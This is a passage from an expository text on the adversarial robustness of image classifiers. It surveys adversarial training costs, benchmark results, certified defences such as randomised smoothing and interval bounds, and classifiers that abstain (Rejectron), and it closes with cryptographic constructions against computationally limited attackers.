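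Their unit is one forward pass, in which the network computes its answer for an image. An ordinary training step takes about three units: one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass, which computes gradients for the weights and the intermediate values. An attack step doesn't need gradients for the weights, so its backward pass takes only one unit and the whole step takes two. Ten steps take 20 units. The version of adversarial training that they used also compares the model's answers on the clean and the attacked image. This adds one unit during the attack and brings the update to six, for a total of 27 units, or nine times the ordinary three. Without the comparison, the total is 23 units, or just under eight times the ordinary three.

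Training a small image classifier is still practical when it takes nine times as much computation. The larger difficulty is that robust networks also seem to need more weights and far more images, and the computation for this larger training run is also multiplied by nine.

### The best results so far

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests robust image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and also accepts results from attacks designed against a particular model. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies correctly under these attacks. Its accuracy against every allowed attack could be lower than this figure, but not higher. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's 186 models with ordinary classifiers. The table gives the most robust model in each category, next to the best ordinary accuracy on the same images. CIFAR-100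 has a hundred classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has a thousand classes of larger ones.

| Images | Allowed change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

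The four leading models all use MeanSparse, a method from 2024, and as of July 2026 the leaderboard had no entries newer than 2024. Muthukumar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that progress on it had levelled off.

The last column overstates how much robustness itself reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary models also have better designs. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the average loss of clean accuracy was 7.6 percentage points for the first row's category and 8.5 for ImageNet. That is still a large loss to accept for protection against an attack that a product may never face, and a company that sorts holiday photographs would probably not accept it.

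An average over test images also doesn't show how weak the defence is in the worst cases. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, studied such cases by planting them in the training data. They picked training images close to a class boundary, relabelled each as the runner-up class, trained the model with the usual defence, and checked whether a change inside the ball could make the model predict the original label. With 1% of the training images relabelled, this worked on 91.10% of the planted images that the model had learned, while a conventional attack succeeded on 36.82% of ordinary ones. The comparison favours the attack on planted images, because their labels are wrong and the attack pushes the model back toward the correct ones. The result still shows that a model can have a respectable average and regions where the defence does almost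 nothing.

### How much more computing it would take

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether scale alone could close the gap. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million artificial images, produced by image generators of varying quality, and fitted a curve to the resulting loss. For perfect artificial images it has the form

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E,$$

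where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of images, and $E$ the loss that remains however large both become. The fit was useful in practice. It indicated that the previous record holder had too many weights for its training budget, and a network less than a third of its size, trained with the same amount of computing, beat it by about one point. Their largest run reached 73.71% robust accuracy, then a record, with a little over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

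The same curve puts human performance at about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times as many. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that this would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. The exact figures deserve little trust because they extrapolate over nine orders of magnitude, and the curve describes one family of networks trained in one way. But it is good evidence against relying on bigger computers alone.

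The curve also flattens out near 90% instead of 100%. To find out why, three members of the research team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the record network had got wrong. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, average human accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer matched their labels. In some, the object had become unrecognisable. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the human judges gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had made the image look passably like another class.

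The panel was small and not very independent, since all three judges came from the team that ran the study, and 32-by-32 photographs are hard to read even when unaltered. The 90% isn't a worst-case figure for people either, because the attack was aimed at the network. Even so, the result undermines the assumption that changes of 8/255 don't change the correct label. That assumption fails for about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set, and on those images the benchmark counts a sensible answer as an error. Leaving them out raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The problem may also grow as defences improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues (2023), who found that attacks built against robust networks fool people more easily than attacks built against ordinary ones.

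### Certificates from random noise

All the robust accuracies above depend on which attacks researchers tried. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example of what such tests can miss. They attacked an image of a handwritten eight with 200 projected gradient steps from each of ten starting points, and the network still classified it as an eight. An exhaustive search of the same ball then found an image that the network classified as a two.

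Randomised smoothing avoids the search. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier and build a new one that answers by vote. It adds random bell-curve noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value, runs the original classifier on many such noisy copies, and returns the most common class. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability of the winning class under the noise, and $p_B$ an upper bound on the probability of any other class. Then no change with an $\ell_2$ length below

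$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the vote. The function $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a number, and $\Phi^{-1}$ goes the other way, from the probability to the number.

The guarantee holds because the noisy copies of an image and those of a slightly shifted version overlap heavily, so the vote shares can't differ much. For a shift of length $r$, the worst possible classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Even then, the winner's share falls no lower than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma)$ and a rival's share rises no higher than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + r/\sigma)$. The first bound stays above the second as long as $r$ is less than $R$. The argument doesn't depend on the network's internal workings, so it applies to networks of any size.

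When $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is about 2.326 and $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ is about $-2.326$. The radius is then $0.25 \times 4.652$, or about 1.16, which is more than twice the usual $\ell_2$ radius for CIFAR-10.

The example is favourable, because the network has to recognise the object in 99% of the noisy copies even though noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a standard deviation of half the full brightness range. The defender must also estimate $p_A$ by sampling. To be 99.9% confident that it is at least 0.99, the defender needs 688 noisy copies, even if the network assigns all of them to the winning class. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the certified radius rises only to about 1.9. A prediction now takes hundreds or thousands of runs of the network instead of one, and there is still a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

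It also covers $\ell_\infty$ attacks poorly. To cover every change of up to 8/255 per value on a CIFAR-10 image, the $\ell_2$ radius has to be 1.74, so 1.16 is too small. The required radius grows with the square root of the number of values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a radius of 1.16 does not cover every change of even 1/255 per value.

### Certificates from intervals

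Interval bound propagation, the method that Gowal and colleagues study, works directly with the $\ell_\infty$ ball. It keeps a lowest and a highest possible value for every number inside the network, starting with $x_i - \varepsilon$ and $x_i + \varepsilon$ for the inputs. If a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix $W$ and adds $b$, the midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$ of the intervals become

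$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ replaces every entry by its absolute value. This is the linear example's sum of absolute weights, applied layer by layer. A function that only ever rises, such as the one that replaces negative numbers with zero, acts on the two ends of each interval separately. If the true class's lowest possible score at the end exceeds every other class's highest, no change in the ball can alter the answer. The whole calculation costs about as much as two forward passes, and the guarantee involves no chance.

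The intervals can be wider than necessary because they do not record how the numbers depend on each other. Suppose an input lies between $-1$ and $1$, one layer makes two copies of it, and the next subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero, but the interval calculation uses only the range of each copy, so it returns the range from $-2$ to $2$. This excess width accumulates over many layers, and for a network trained in the ordinary way the final intervals are usually too wide to certify anything.

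Gowal and colleagues therefore put the interval bound into the training loss and raised $\varepsilon$ slowly from zero, so that the network learned weights that keep the bounds fairly tight. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an exact solver could not certify 67.96% of the test images, compared with 78.22% for the best earlier method. On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, 93.87% could not be certified even at a radius of 1/255, while random guessing would fail on 99.9%. Later methods may well do better than these 2018 results, which give an idea of how much harder it is to prove a network robust than to have it survive a list of attacks.

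Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, took a different route to a guarantee by changing the limit itself. Their attacker faces no hard boundary and instead pays for distance, choosing $z$ to maximise

$$\ell(h(z), y) - \gamma\, c(z, x),$$

where $c$ is a cost that grows with the distance from $x$ and $\gamma$ is its price. If the loss changes smoothly and the price is high enough, the cost term outweighs the bumps in the loss, and the expression has a single peak that gradient steps reliably find. The attack in the training loop is then provably close to the worst one. This doesn't help with ReLU networks, whose loss has sharp corners and for which attacking stays NP-hard. Training took five to ten times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial training. The catch is that a high price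 means a timid attacker, and Sinha and colleagues promise guarantees only for small to moderate robustness.

### Attacks from outside the ball

A defence for the ball would be more valuable if it also protected against other small changes. Dai and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes of 8/255. They let the attacker choose between changes in that ball and one other kind of change, and in the final test among all the kinds. The last column shows the results for a second network, trained with an extra penalty that they propose.

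| What the attacker may use | Accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.83% | 72.91% |
| The trained ball | 47.47% | 48.84% |
| $\ell_\infty$ changes up to 12/255 | 28.09% | 33.69% |
| Trained ball or $\ell_2$ changes up to 1 | 24.94% | 24.38% |
| Trained ball or slight warping | 4.38% | 18.62% |
| Trained ball or recolouring | 47.47% | 48.84% |
| Any of these | 2.48% | 12.59% |

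Recolouring gave the attacker no new options, but warping sharply reduced the network's accuracy. Sliding an image sideways by one pixel can change a value on a sharp black-and-white edge by the full 255/255, almost 32 times the trained radius, although nobody would call it a different picture. Rotations can exceed the radius in the same way, and Muthukumar and colleagues list them among the harmless distortions that networks handle badly. Against the combined attacker, the adversarially trained network did worse than a program that gives every image the same label, which with ten classes gets about 10% right under any attack.

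The penalty in the last column comes from a theorem. Let $f(z)$ be the list of features that the network computes from an image, and define the variation over a set of attacks $T$ as

$$V(T) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{z,\,z' \in T(x)} \lVert f(z) - f(z') \rVert_2\Big].$$

If the defender trained against a smaller set $S$, the average loss under the larger set $T$ exceeds the average loss under $S$ by at most $c\,V(T)$, where the constant $c$ depends on how steeply the loss and the network's last stage can change. The increase is therefore small if attacks in $T$ hardly move the model's features.

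Since the defender doesn't know $T$, Dai and colleagues penalise $V(S)$ instead of $V(T)$. They prove that the two are related in a fixed way if the features are linear functions of the image. For deep networks, they plotted $V(S)$ and $V(T)$ for 315 saved models. Doubling the $\ell_\infty$ radius raised the variation by a factor of at most 1.72. When the defender trained on the $\ell_2$ ball and the attacker could also use the $\ell_\infty$ ball, the factor reached 16.12, which makes the bound nearly useless. These factors were measured on the plotted networks and could be larger for others. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can be quite loose.

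The penalty raised accuracy against the combined attacker from 2.48% to 12.59%, but lowered clean accuracy by ten points. In the same study, a network trained against a distance modelled on human perception, again with the penalty, did better, with 28.8% accuracy against a similar combination of attacks and 72.5% clean accuracy. But it scored only 29.4% inside the 8/255 ball, so it gave up some protection there in exchange for broader protection.

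*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that a benchmark called MultiRobustBench tested sixteen defended models against nine kinds of attack at twenty strengths, and that the worst-case accuracy was lower than random guessing would achieve.

### Letting the data shape the set

The ball includes some changes that alter the label and excludes many that don't. Muthukumar and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a rose hip. Noise, motion blur and stronger colours can each change some pixel values by 240/255 and still leave an obvious rose hip. Another change of the same $\ell_\infty$ size turns the picture into a different class, so no radius can allow the first three changes and exclude this one.

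Muthukumar and colleagues propose measuring the direction of a change as well as its size. For an image $x$, every training image $\tilde{x}$ with a different label defines an unsafe direction, the straight line from $x$ toward $\tilde{x}$. The threat of a change is how far it goes along the unsafe direction it lines up with best. A change that blends in another class's features scores high, while even strong random noise scores low because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, it is nearly at right angles to any given line. The set of changes below a given threat is convex, so projecting onto it is efficient, which let them run an adapted AutoAttack against existing robust models.

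Unlike perceptual distances, this measure doesn't rely on the internal features of an additional neural network, which attackers can also fool. But its quality depends on the training images. A change that alters the correct label in a way no training example suggests would count as safe.

The proposal deals well with the complaint that the ball misplaces the boundary between safe and unsafe images. It is less helpful on whether attackers will stay within that boundary. Someone trying to get a forbidden photograph past a filter doesn't care whether the change preserves the filter designer's label, as long as the photograph is still usable.

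### Is the ball worth defending?

Gilmer and colleagues objected that no known product faces an attacker who must keep changes imperceptible, and their objection has held up well. None of the work on norm balls described here offers evidence that real attackers respect a radius of 8/255, so that limit remains an assumption. Dai and colleagues, who build defences themselves, call the limit unrealistic in practice.

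Mądry and colleagues described robustness to well-defined classes of attack as a stepping stone. They argue that a model that fails a modest test can't pass a harder one. This holds whenever the real attacker can make every change in the ball of permitted pixel changes. Someone who uploads image files directly usually can, so a model that errs on a quarter of CIFAR-10 images under attacks within the ball errs on at least as many against that person, apart from any images whose original labels the attack has made wrong. The argument is weaker for attackers who can't control individual pixels, for example because the model receives its images from a camera.

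However, the argument only supports using the ball to rule models out. The model with the best score in the ball may not do best elsewhere, and Dai and colleagues' results include a small counterexample. They trained three networks of different designs against the same 8/255 ball without the penalty. The networks' accuracies inside the ball were 49.86%, 47.47% and 44.36%. Against the combined attacker, their accuracies were 1.10%, 2.48% and 4.35%, which reverses the ranking. Three networks with scores this low prove little about the general pattern.

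A stronger argument for this set is that claims about it can be checked. Because everyone uses the same set of allowed attacks, an outsider can rerun the test and show that a claim was wrong. Talluri recounts that when the developers of AutoAttack retested more than fifty published defences, they found lower robust accuracy than reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. A claim of robustness to "realistic" attacks would have been much harder to refute. Certificates need a precise set even more, because a certificate is a proof about every attack in the set.

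RobustBench also defends research on norm balls for other reasons, such as better transfer learning and networks whose reasoning is easier to interpret. Those may be good reasons to train such models, but they have nothing to do with attackers. For security, a score measured within a norm ball is useful for comparing training methods and finding weak ones. A defender would need a separate reason to expect small changes before treating the score as an estimate of how often a deployed system will fail, and so far nobody has supplied one.

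## Arbitrary inputs, when the model may decline to answer

A defence against small changes doesn't guarantee protection against large ones. Yuan and colleagues (2019) found that people who post banned explicit images often distort them conspicuously, for example by placing a big coloured rectangle over them. A defender can respond by putting no limit on the attacker. To make the model's task easier, the defender then lets it decline to answer and doesn't count a refusal as an error.

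Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved that this trade can work. The learner gets labelled examples from some source and then a batch of test inputs, any of which the attacker may have replaced with anything. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the training data, the model, the true labelling rule and the learner's code. The right answer is the true label of whatever the attacker submits. The proof assumes that the true rule belongs to the family of models the learner uses and doesn't change after training.

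A model that must always answer may be unable to match the true label, as in the earlier example where the label is one of two bits that always agree in the data. A model that may decline can refuse every input whose two bits differ. The bits agree in every ordinary input, so the model never refuses one.

### Why the learner has to see the batch

Letting a model refuse inputs isn't enough if it has to decide in advance which ones to refuse. An attacker who finds one input that the model confidently gets wrong can submit it a thousand times. Each copy may look normal on its own, so the learner has to look at the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs to notice the repetition before deciding which to answer. Learning theorists call this transductive learning.

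Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with intervals on a line. Suppose inputs are numbers from 0 to 100, and the correct answer is "yes" inside one unknown interval and "no" outside it. If the "yes" examples in the training data range from 40 to 60 and the nearest "no" examples are 37 and 64, one end of the interval must lie between 37 and 40 and the other between 60 and 64. A model can avoid all errors by declining to answer for numbers in those two gaps.

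Now suppose all 10,000 training examples are "no". The interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring examples, so a model could rule out errors only by refusing nearly every new number, including ordinary ones. A learner that sees the test batch can do better. If the attacker puts 3,000 of the 10,000 test inputs between 70.00 and 70.01, where there is no training example, answering "no" would be wrong 3,000 times if the interval contains them all. The learner therefore refuses that gap and answers "no" everywhere else. Because the interval has to fit inside a single gap, the number of errors is at most the number of test inputs in the most crowded gap where the learner still answers.

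### Searching for rival models

The algorithm, Rejectron, does the same for any family of models:

1. Fit a model $h$ to the training examples.
2. Search the family for a rival that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on as many test inputs as possible, ignoring those already refused.
3. If the rival disagrees on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch, refuse every input on which the two differ and return to step 2.
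4. Otherwise stop, and answer the remaining inputs with $h$.

In the interval example, $h$ always answers "no". The first rival is an interval that covers the crowded gap, and it disagrees with $h$ on 30% of the batch. Once the learner declines to answer in that gap, no rival disagrees with $h$ on more than a few inputs, and the search ends.

The true rule fits the training data, so it is one of the possible rivals. After the last round, $h$ is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch, because otherwise the true rule would disagree with it on more than $\varepsilon$ of the inputs and the search would have continued.

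Refusals of ordinary inputs are rare for a different reason. Since $h$ and all the rivals agree on the training examples, the learner never refuses one. Each round removes more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ rounds, and a short list of models from the family describes everything the learner refuses. If a region with such a short description contains none of the training inputs, it is unlikely to contain many other inputs from the same source.

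The attacker sees $h$ before choosing the batch and can work out which inputs the learner will refuse. But the learner decides what to refuse after the attacker has chosen the batch, whereas an adaptive attacker usually acts after the defence is complete.

### The guarantee in numbers

Suppose the family has VC dimension $d$, and the learner gets $n$ training examples and $n$ test inputs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner answers at most a share $\varepsilon^*$ of the batch wrongly, and it refuses at most a share $\varepsilon^*$ of the inputs that the batch contained before the attacker changed it, where

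$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

Intervals have VC dimension 2, so with $\delta = 0.01$, $\varepsilon^*$ is 7.6% for 10,000 examples and 0.9% for a million. The learner can also trade errors against refusals. With a million examples, it can keep errors to 0.1% of the batch if it may refuse up to 8.4% of ordinary inputs.

The formula gives only a weak guarantee for large models. With a VC dimension of a million, which is modest for a neural network, getting $\varepsilon^*$ down to 5% would take about 29 billion labelled examples and as many test inputs. Cutting the error tenfold takes about a hundred times the data, compared with about ten times in ordinary learning, where the error shrinks roughly as $d/n$. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some families no learner can avoid this square-root dependence, and that the number of test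 inputs has to grow along with the number of training examples.

The guarantee also limits only the share of errors in a batch. In the interval example with $\varepsilon$ at 7.6%, an attacker could put 700 inputs into one gap, stay below the threshold and get 700 wrong answers. That may be tolerable for a filter meant to keep most spam out, but it does not protect against an attacker who needs to succeed only once. And since the error is a share of the whole batch, including refused inputs, a large part of the answers the model does give may be wrong when it refuses nearly everything.

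In their experiments, Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simpler method. They trained one classifier to recognise eight lower-case handwritten letters and another to tell training inputs from test inputs, and refused any input that the second classifier clearly identified as a test input. Half of one test batch consisted of near-copies of eight misclassified letters, one from each class, and half of another consisted of capitals. With a suitable threshold, the method made few errors on either batch and refused few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a network that decides what to refuse without seeing the batch, had an error rate of 0.81% on the batch with capitals but 76.78% on the batch with near-copies. However, thousands of near-copies are easy to detect, and the simulated attacker did not try to hide them.

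### What refusals cost

The guarantee limits only refusals of ordinary inputs. If an attacker replaces 60% of the batch, the model may refuse all of the replacements, but its refusals of untouched inputs can make up at most $\varepsilon^*$ of the batch. An attacker therefore can't shut out other users this way, but can overwhelm whoever has to handle the refused inputs.

Inputs can also be unfamiliar without any attacker. A model trained on lung scans from before 2019 might refuse scans that show COVID-19, which could be useful if a doctor then looks at them. But a model trained mostly on light-skinned faces might refuse dark-skinned ones. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using their method in such cases and recommend collecting more varied data.

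Another drawback is having to wait for a batch of inputs. An image host could answer at once, then run the algorithm every night and take down what it flags, but a car that has to recognise a pedestrian can't wait. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) adapts Rejectron to systems that imitate an expert over a series of steps, as in driving. The adapted system compares its planned action at each step with those of a few rival policies that also fit the training data, and stops at the first disagreement. It still needs unlabelled recordings of the expert in the new environment beforehand. The analysis also ignores any harm that occurs after the system stops, so it applies only where stopping is safe.

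The assumption that some model in the family is perfect matters too. If the best model is wrong on up to 2% of both training and test inputs, no learner can guarantee that errors and refusals of ordinary inputs both stay below 5%.

Finally, the search in step 2 may take too much computing. Goldwasser and colleagues turn it into an ordinary training problem. They label each test input with the opposite of what $h$ answers, add $n+1$ copies of every training example so that getting one wrong outweighs anything a rival could gain on the test inputs, and look for the model with the fewest errors on the combined data. Finding that model, which is called empirical risk minimisation, is NP-hard even for some very simple families, as Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*. In practice, a defender could train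 a neural network on the combined data, but if the training missed a rival, the guarantee on errors would fail.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Two years earlier, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) had proposed a contest for models that may abstain. Defenders would submit a program that labels a photograph "bird" or "bicycle" or declines to answer. It could abstain on at most 20% of a set of ordinary photographs, but on any number of the attackers' images. Attackers would get the code and the weights, and could submit any image that human judges unanimously considered a bird or a bicycle. One confident mistake would break a defence, and the first defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize money.

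These rules were harder on the defender than Rejectron's setting because the model had to judge each image without seeing a batch and could make no errors, but easier because ambiguous images didn't count.

The organisers began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks. An undefended network correctly classified all the clean photographs it answered, but only 1.6% and 4.0% of images from the two attacks that altered pixels. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% against everything in the warm-up. That was weak evidence of robustness, since Brown and colleagues had already shown that the trivial trick of adding random noise and hiding the model's confidence stopped both pixel attacks.

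The main contest apparently never opened, so it never tested whether any model could meet its standard. According to the contest's page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, the organisers were checking the winning entry and preparing to launch. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, shows this notice with the date April 2020. The code has not changed since 17 September 2020, according to Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a listing updated in December 2025.

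### Algorithms that run in reasonable time

Seeing the batch can help even when the model has to answer everything, provided the attacker is limited again. In *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021), the learner looks for a model that is right throughout the neighbourhood of each training example and gives a single answer throughout the neighbourhood of each test input. The unseen original of a test input lies in that neighbourhood, so the attacker's change doesn't affect the label. The error is at most about $d \log_2(2n)/n$ if some model in the family is perfect at twice the attacker's radius. When the paper appeared, this learner needed exponentially fewer examples than the best known method without a batch. The 2026 results on voting have since removed most of that advantage. This learner still needs only one model, but finding it can be intractable.

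For unrestricted attackers, theorists have looked for assumptions that make the computation feasible. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) lets the learner reject a whole batch. The learner must have small error on the source of any batch it accepts, and it must accept with high probability when that source is the same as in training. One of the paper's methods checks whether the batch and the training source have matching averages for single features, products of two features, and so on up to products of $k$. If the averages match, the learner fits a polynomial of degree $k$ to the training data. This works when the true rule lies between two such polynomials that are close to each other, because matching averages then ensure that low error in training means low error on the batch.

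The method is efficient for linear classifiers and several other families when the training inputs follow a bell curve or consist of independent random bits. But for monotone functions, where switching a bit on never turns a "yes" into a "no", any such learner takes time exponential in the number of bits, considerably longer than ordinary learning takes.

Rejecting whole batches is also brittle. Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that the averages can fail to match after a tiny shift, so an attacker who controls a few inputs might get everybody's inputs rejected. Their algorithm removes outliers instead. It finds a polynomial whose squared value is far larger on average in the batch than in training, refuses the inputs with the most extreme values, and repeats. This gave the first efficient algorithms for refusing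 individual inputs, though they are efficient only in the theoretical sense. Learning a linear classifier from noisy labels takes time of about $d^{1/\varepsilon^4}$, where $d$ is now the number of features, ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent. For an error allowance of 10%, that is $d^{10{,}000}$.

Later algorithms are faster. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) separates training from testing, so that the slow part happens once and checking a batch takes polynomial time. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) also uses the fitted model's outputs to search for outliers. For rules that output "yes" when every condition in at least one of $s$ lists holds, this reduces the exponent of the running time from about $\sqrt{s}$ to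 about $\log^2 s$ if the inputs are made of independent random bits.

Photographs and emails don't follow such simple distributions, but some assumption about the training data seems unavoidable. Klivans, Patel and colleagues proved in 2026 that without one, rejecting whole batches is computationally as hard as refusing individual inputs. Their proof uses a learner that rejects batches to build one that refuses individual inputs. Whenever the original learner rejects a batch, it has detected a difference from the training data, and that difference gives a weak test for single inputs. Repeated tests split the inputs into regions. In each region, either the original learner accepts, or nearly all the inputs come from the batch and the new learner refuses them, or so few come from the batch that errors there hardly matter. Refusing individual inputs was already known to be hard for linear classifiers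 if certain unproved beliefs are true, so rejecting batches is also hard if they are.

The same paper shows how to avoid this problem for linear classifiers. If the learner may ask for the true labels of inputs it chooses before it sees the batch, it can efficiently learn to refuse individual inputs, whatever the training data looks like. The defender then needs someone who can correctly label artificial inputs, but many artificial images may not look like anything recognizable.

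## Attackers with limited computing power

The guarantees for models that may decline to answer hold even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Real attackers have limited computing power, and cryptographers have long relied on this.

An encryption scheme has perfect secrecy if the encrypted message reveals nothing about the original except its length, however much computing an eavesdropper does. This requires a secret key at least as long as the message. Suppose a sender encrypts a 1,000-bit message with a 128-bit key. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power can try all $2^{128}$ keys, which leaves at most $2^{128}$ candidates out of $2^{1000}$ possible messages, and usually only one candidate makes sense. To send a terabyte of records with perfect secrecy, a company would first have to deliver a terabyte-long key by another secure route.

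A short key is enough if the eavesdropper has to try the keys one by one. At a billion billion keys per second, trying them all would take about $10^{13}$ years. But nobody has proved that no faster attack exists, so the security of a short key rests on a hardness assumption.

Cryptographers can achieve some security guarantees only by assuming that the attacker has limited computing power. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) asked in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* whether robust learning could benefit from the same assumption. A defender may not need to certify that no bad input exists, because a bad input does little harm if no attacker can find it.

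### A game between challenger and attacker

Cryptographers usually define security through a game, and Garg and colleagues do the same for robustness:

1. A challenger draws training examples and trains a model $h$ on them.
2. The challenger draws a new example $x$ with label $y$ and gives both to the attacker.
3. The attacker may query $h$ and draw more examples from the same source, and then submits an input $x'$.

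The attacker wins if $x'$ differs from $x$ in at most $b$ bits and $h$ gives $x'$ a label other than $y$. The model may raise an alarm instead of giving a label. The attacker loses if the model does this on an altered input, but an alarm on an unaltered input counts as an error.

A model's computational risk is the highest probability of winning the game that any attacker limited to a polynomial amount of computation can achieve. If the attacker has no such limit, this probability is the robust error. Every step the challenger takes is fast, so anyone who claims to have broken a defence can prove it by playing the game and winning.

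### A classifier that checks signatures

The construction uses digital signatures. The signer holds a secret signing key and publishes a matching verification key. Anyone can use the verification key to check that a signature belongs to a given message, but producing a valid signature for a new message without the signing key is assumed to be infeasible.

Garg and colleagues start with any task and any classifier that does well on ordinary inputs but fails when those inputs are changed slightly. They alter the task so that every input $x$ comes with a signature for $x$. The new classifier answers as the old one would if the signature is valid, and raises an alarm otherwise.

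An attacker who changes $x$ now needs a signature for the changed version. Replacing the signature with a different valid one for the same $x$ achieves nothing, because the old classifier still receives the same $x$.

If the whole task used a single pair of keys, the learner would need the verification key as well as the examples, and nobody without the signing key could generate new examples. Garg and colleagues therefore create a new pair for every example and include the verification key in the input. But then the attacker could create their own pair, sign the altered $x$, and replace the verification key in the input with their own.

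An error-correcting code prevents this by storing a message with enough redundancy that a reader can recover it after some bits have changed. A simple version writes every bit five times and takes the majority, so an attacker has to change three copies to flip one bit. With better codes, the reader can recover the message even after an attacker changes a fixed fraction of all the bits, wherever those changes are.

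Suppose the attacker may change 1,000 bits, and changing 20 bits of $x$ fools the old classifier. A signature has 300 bits, and the encoded verification key has 10,000 bits and can be recovered after 1,000 changes. An attacker with unlimited computing power changes the 20 bits and then tries the $2^{300}$ possible signatures until one is valid. This takes at most 320 changes, which is within the limit. An attacker with realistic computing power can make the same 20 changes but can't find a valid signature, and can't replace the verification key with only 1,000 changes. If the old classifier erred on 5% of ordinary inputs and 95% of attacked ones, the new one errs on about 5% against the realistic attacker and at least 95% against the unlimited one.

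Some systems can't respond to an alarm, such as a car that has to read a traffic sign immediately. For such systems, Garg and colleagues built another task in which the label is 1 if the input carries a valid signature and 0 if it doesn't. Each input contains many copies of the signature, and the classifier answers 1 if any copy is valid. The attacker can't spoil every copy, so the classifier still labels these inputs correctly when the answer is 1. Turning a 0 into a 1 requires a forged signature, which only the unlimited attacker can produce. That attacker makes the classifier wrong half the time, while a limited attacker almost never succeeds.

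### What the construction leaves open

The signature only detects tampering and doesn't improve the old classifier's judgement. Detecting tampering would help if, for example, a trusted camera signed its photographs and the attacker could alter them only afterwards. It wouldn't stop a spammer, who writes the whole email and can sign it too. The proof still needs the cap on changes as well as the limit on computation, because an attacker who could replace the entire input could also replace the verification key.

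Both tasks are artificial, and nobody has shown anything comparable for natural images, which Garg and colleagues list as an open question. They argue that bad inputs could be hard to find because the number of ways to alter an input grows exponentially with its size. That is true, but attackers rarely have to search blindly. In Marro and Lombardi's tests on small image networks, fast attacks found mistakes only a few percent farther away than the nearest one, so a slower attacker would have little to gain. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), whom Garg and colleagues cite, proved that when the parts of an input are independent and the attacker is limited in how many parts it can change, a fast attacker can find bad inputs by changing relatively few of them.

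It is also hard to prove that such a defence works. Garg and colleagues show that any sizeable gap in success between limited and unlimited attackers implies that NP contains hard problems. Suppose an unlimited attacker wins the game with probability at least $\beta$ and no limited attacker wins with probability above $\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is clearly smaller than $\beta$. For a trained model and a new example $x$, one can write the statement "some input within $b$ changes of $x$ gets the wrong label" as a logical formula, and any solution to it is a successful attack. At least a share $\beta$ of these formulas have a solution, but fast algorithms solve at most a share $\alpha$.

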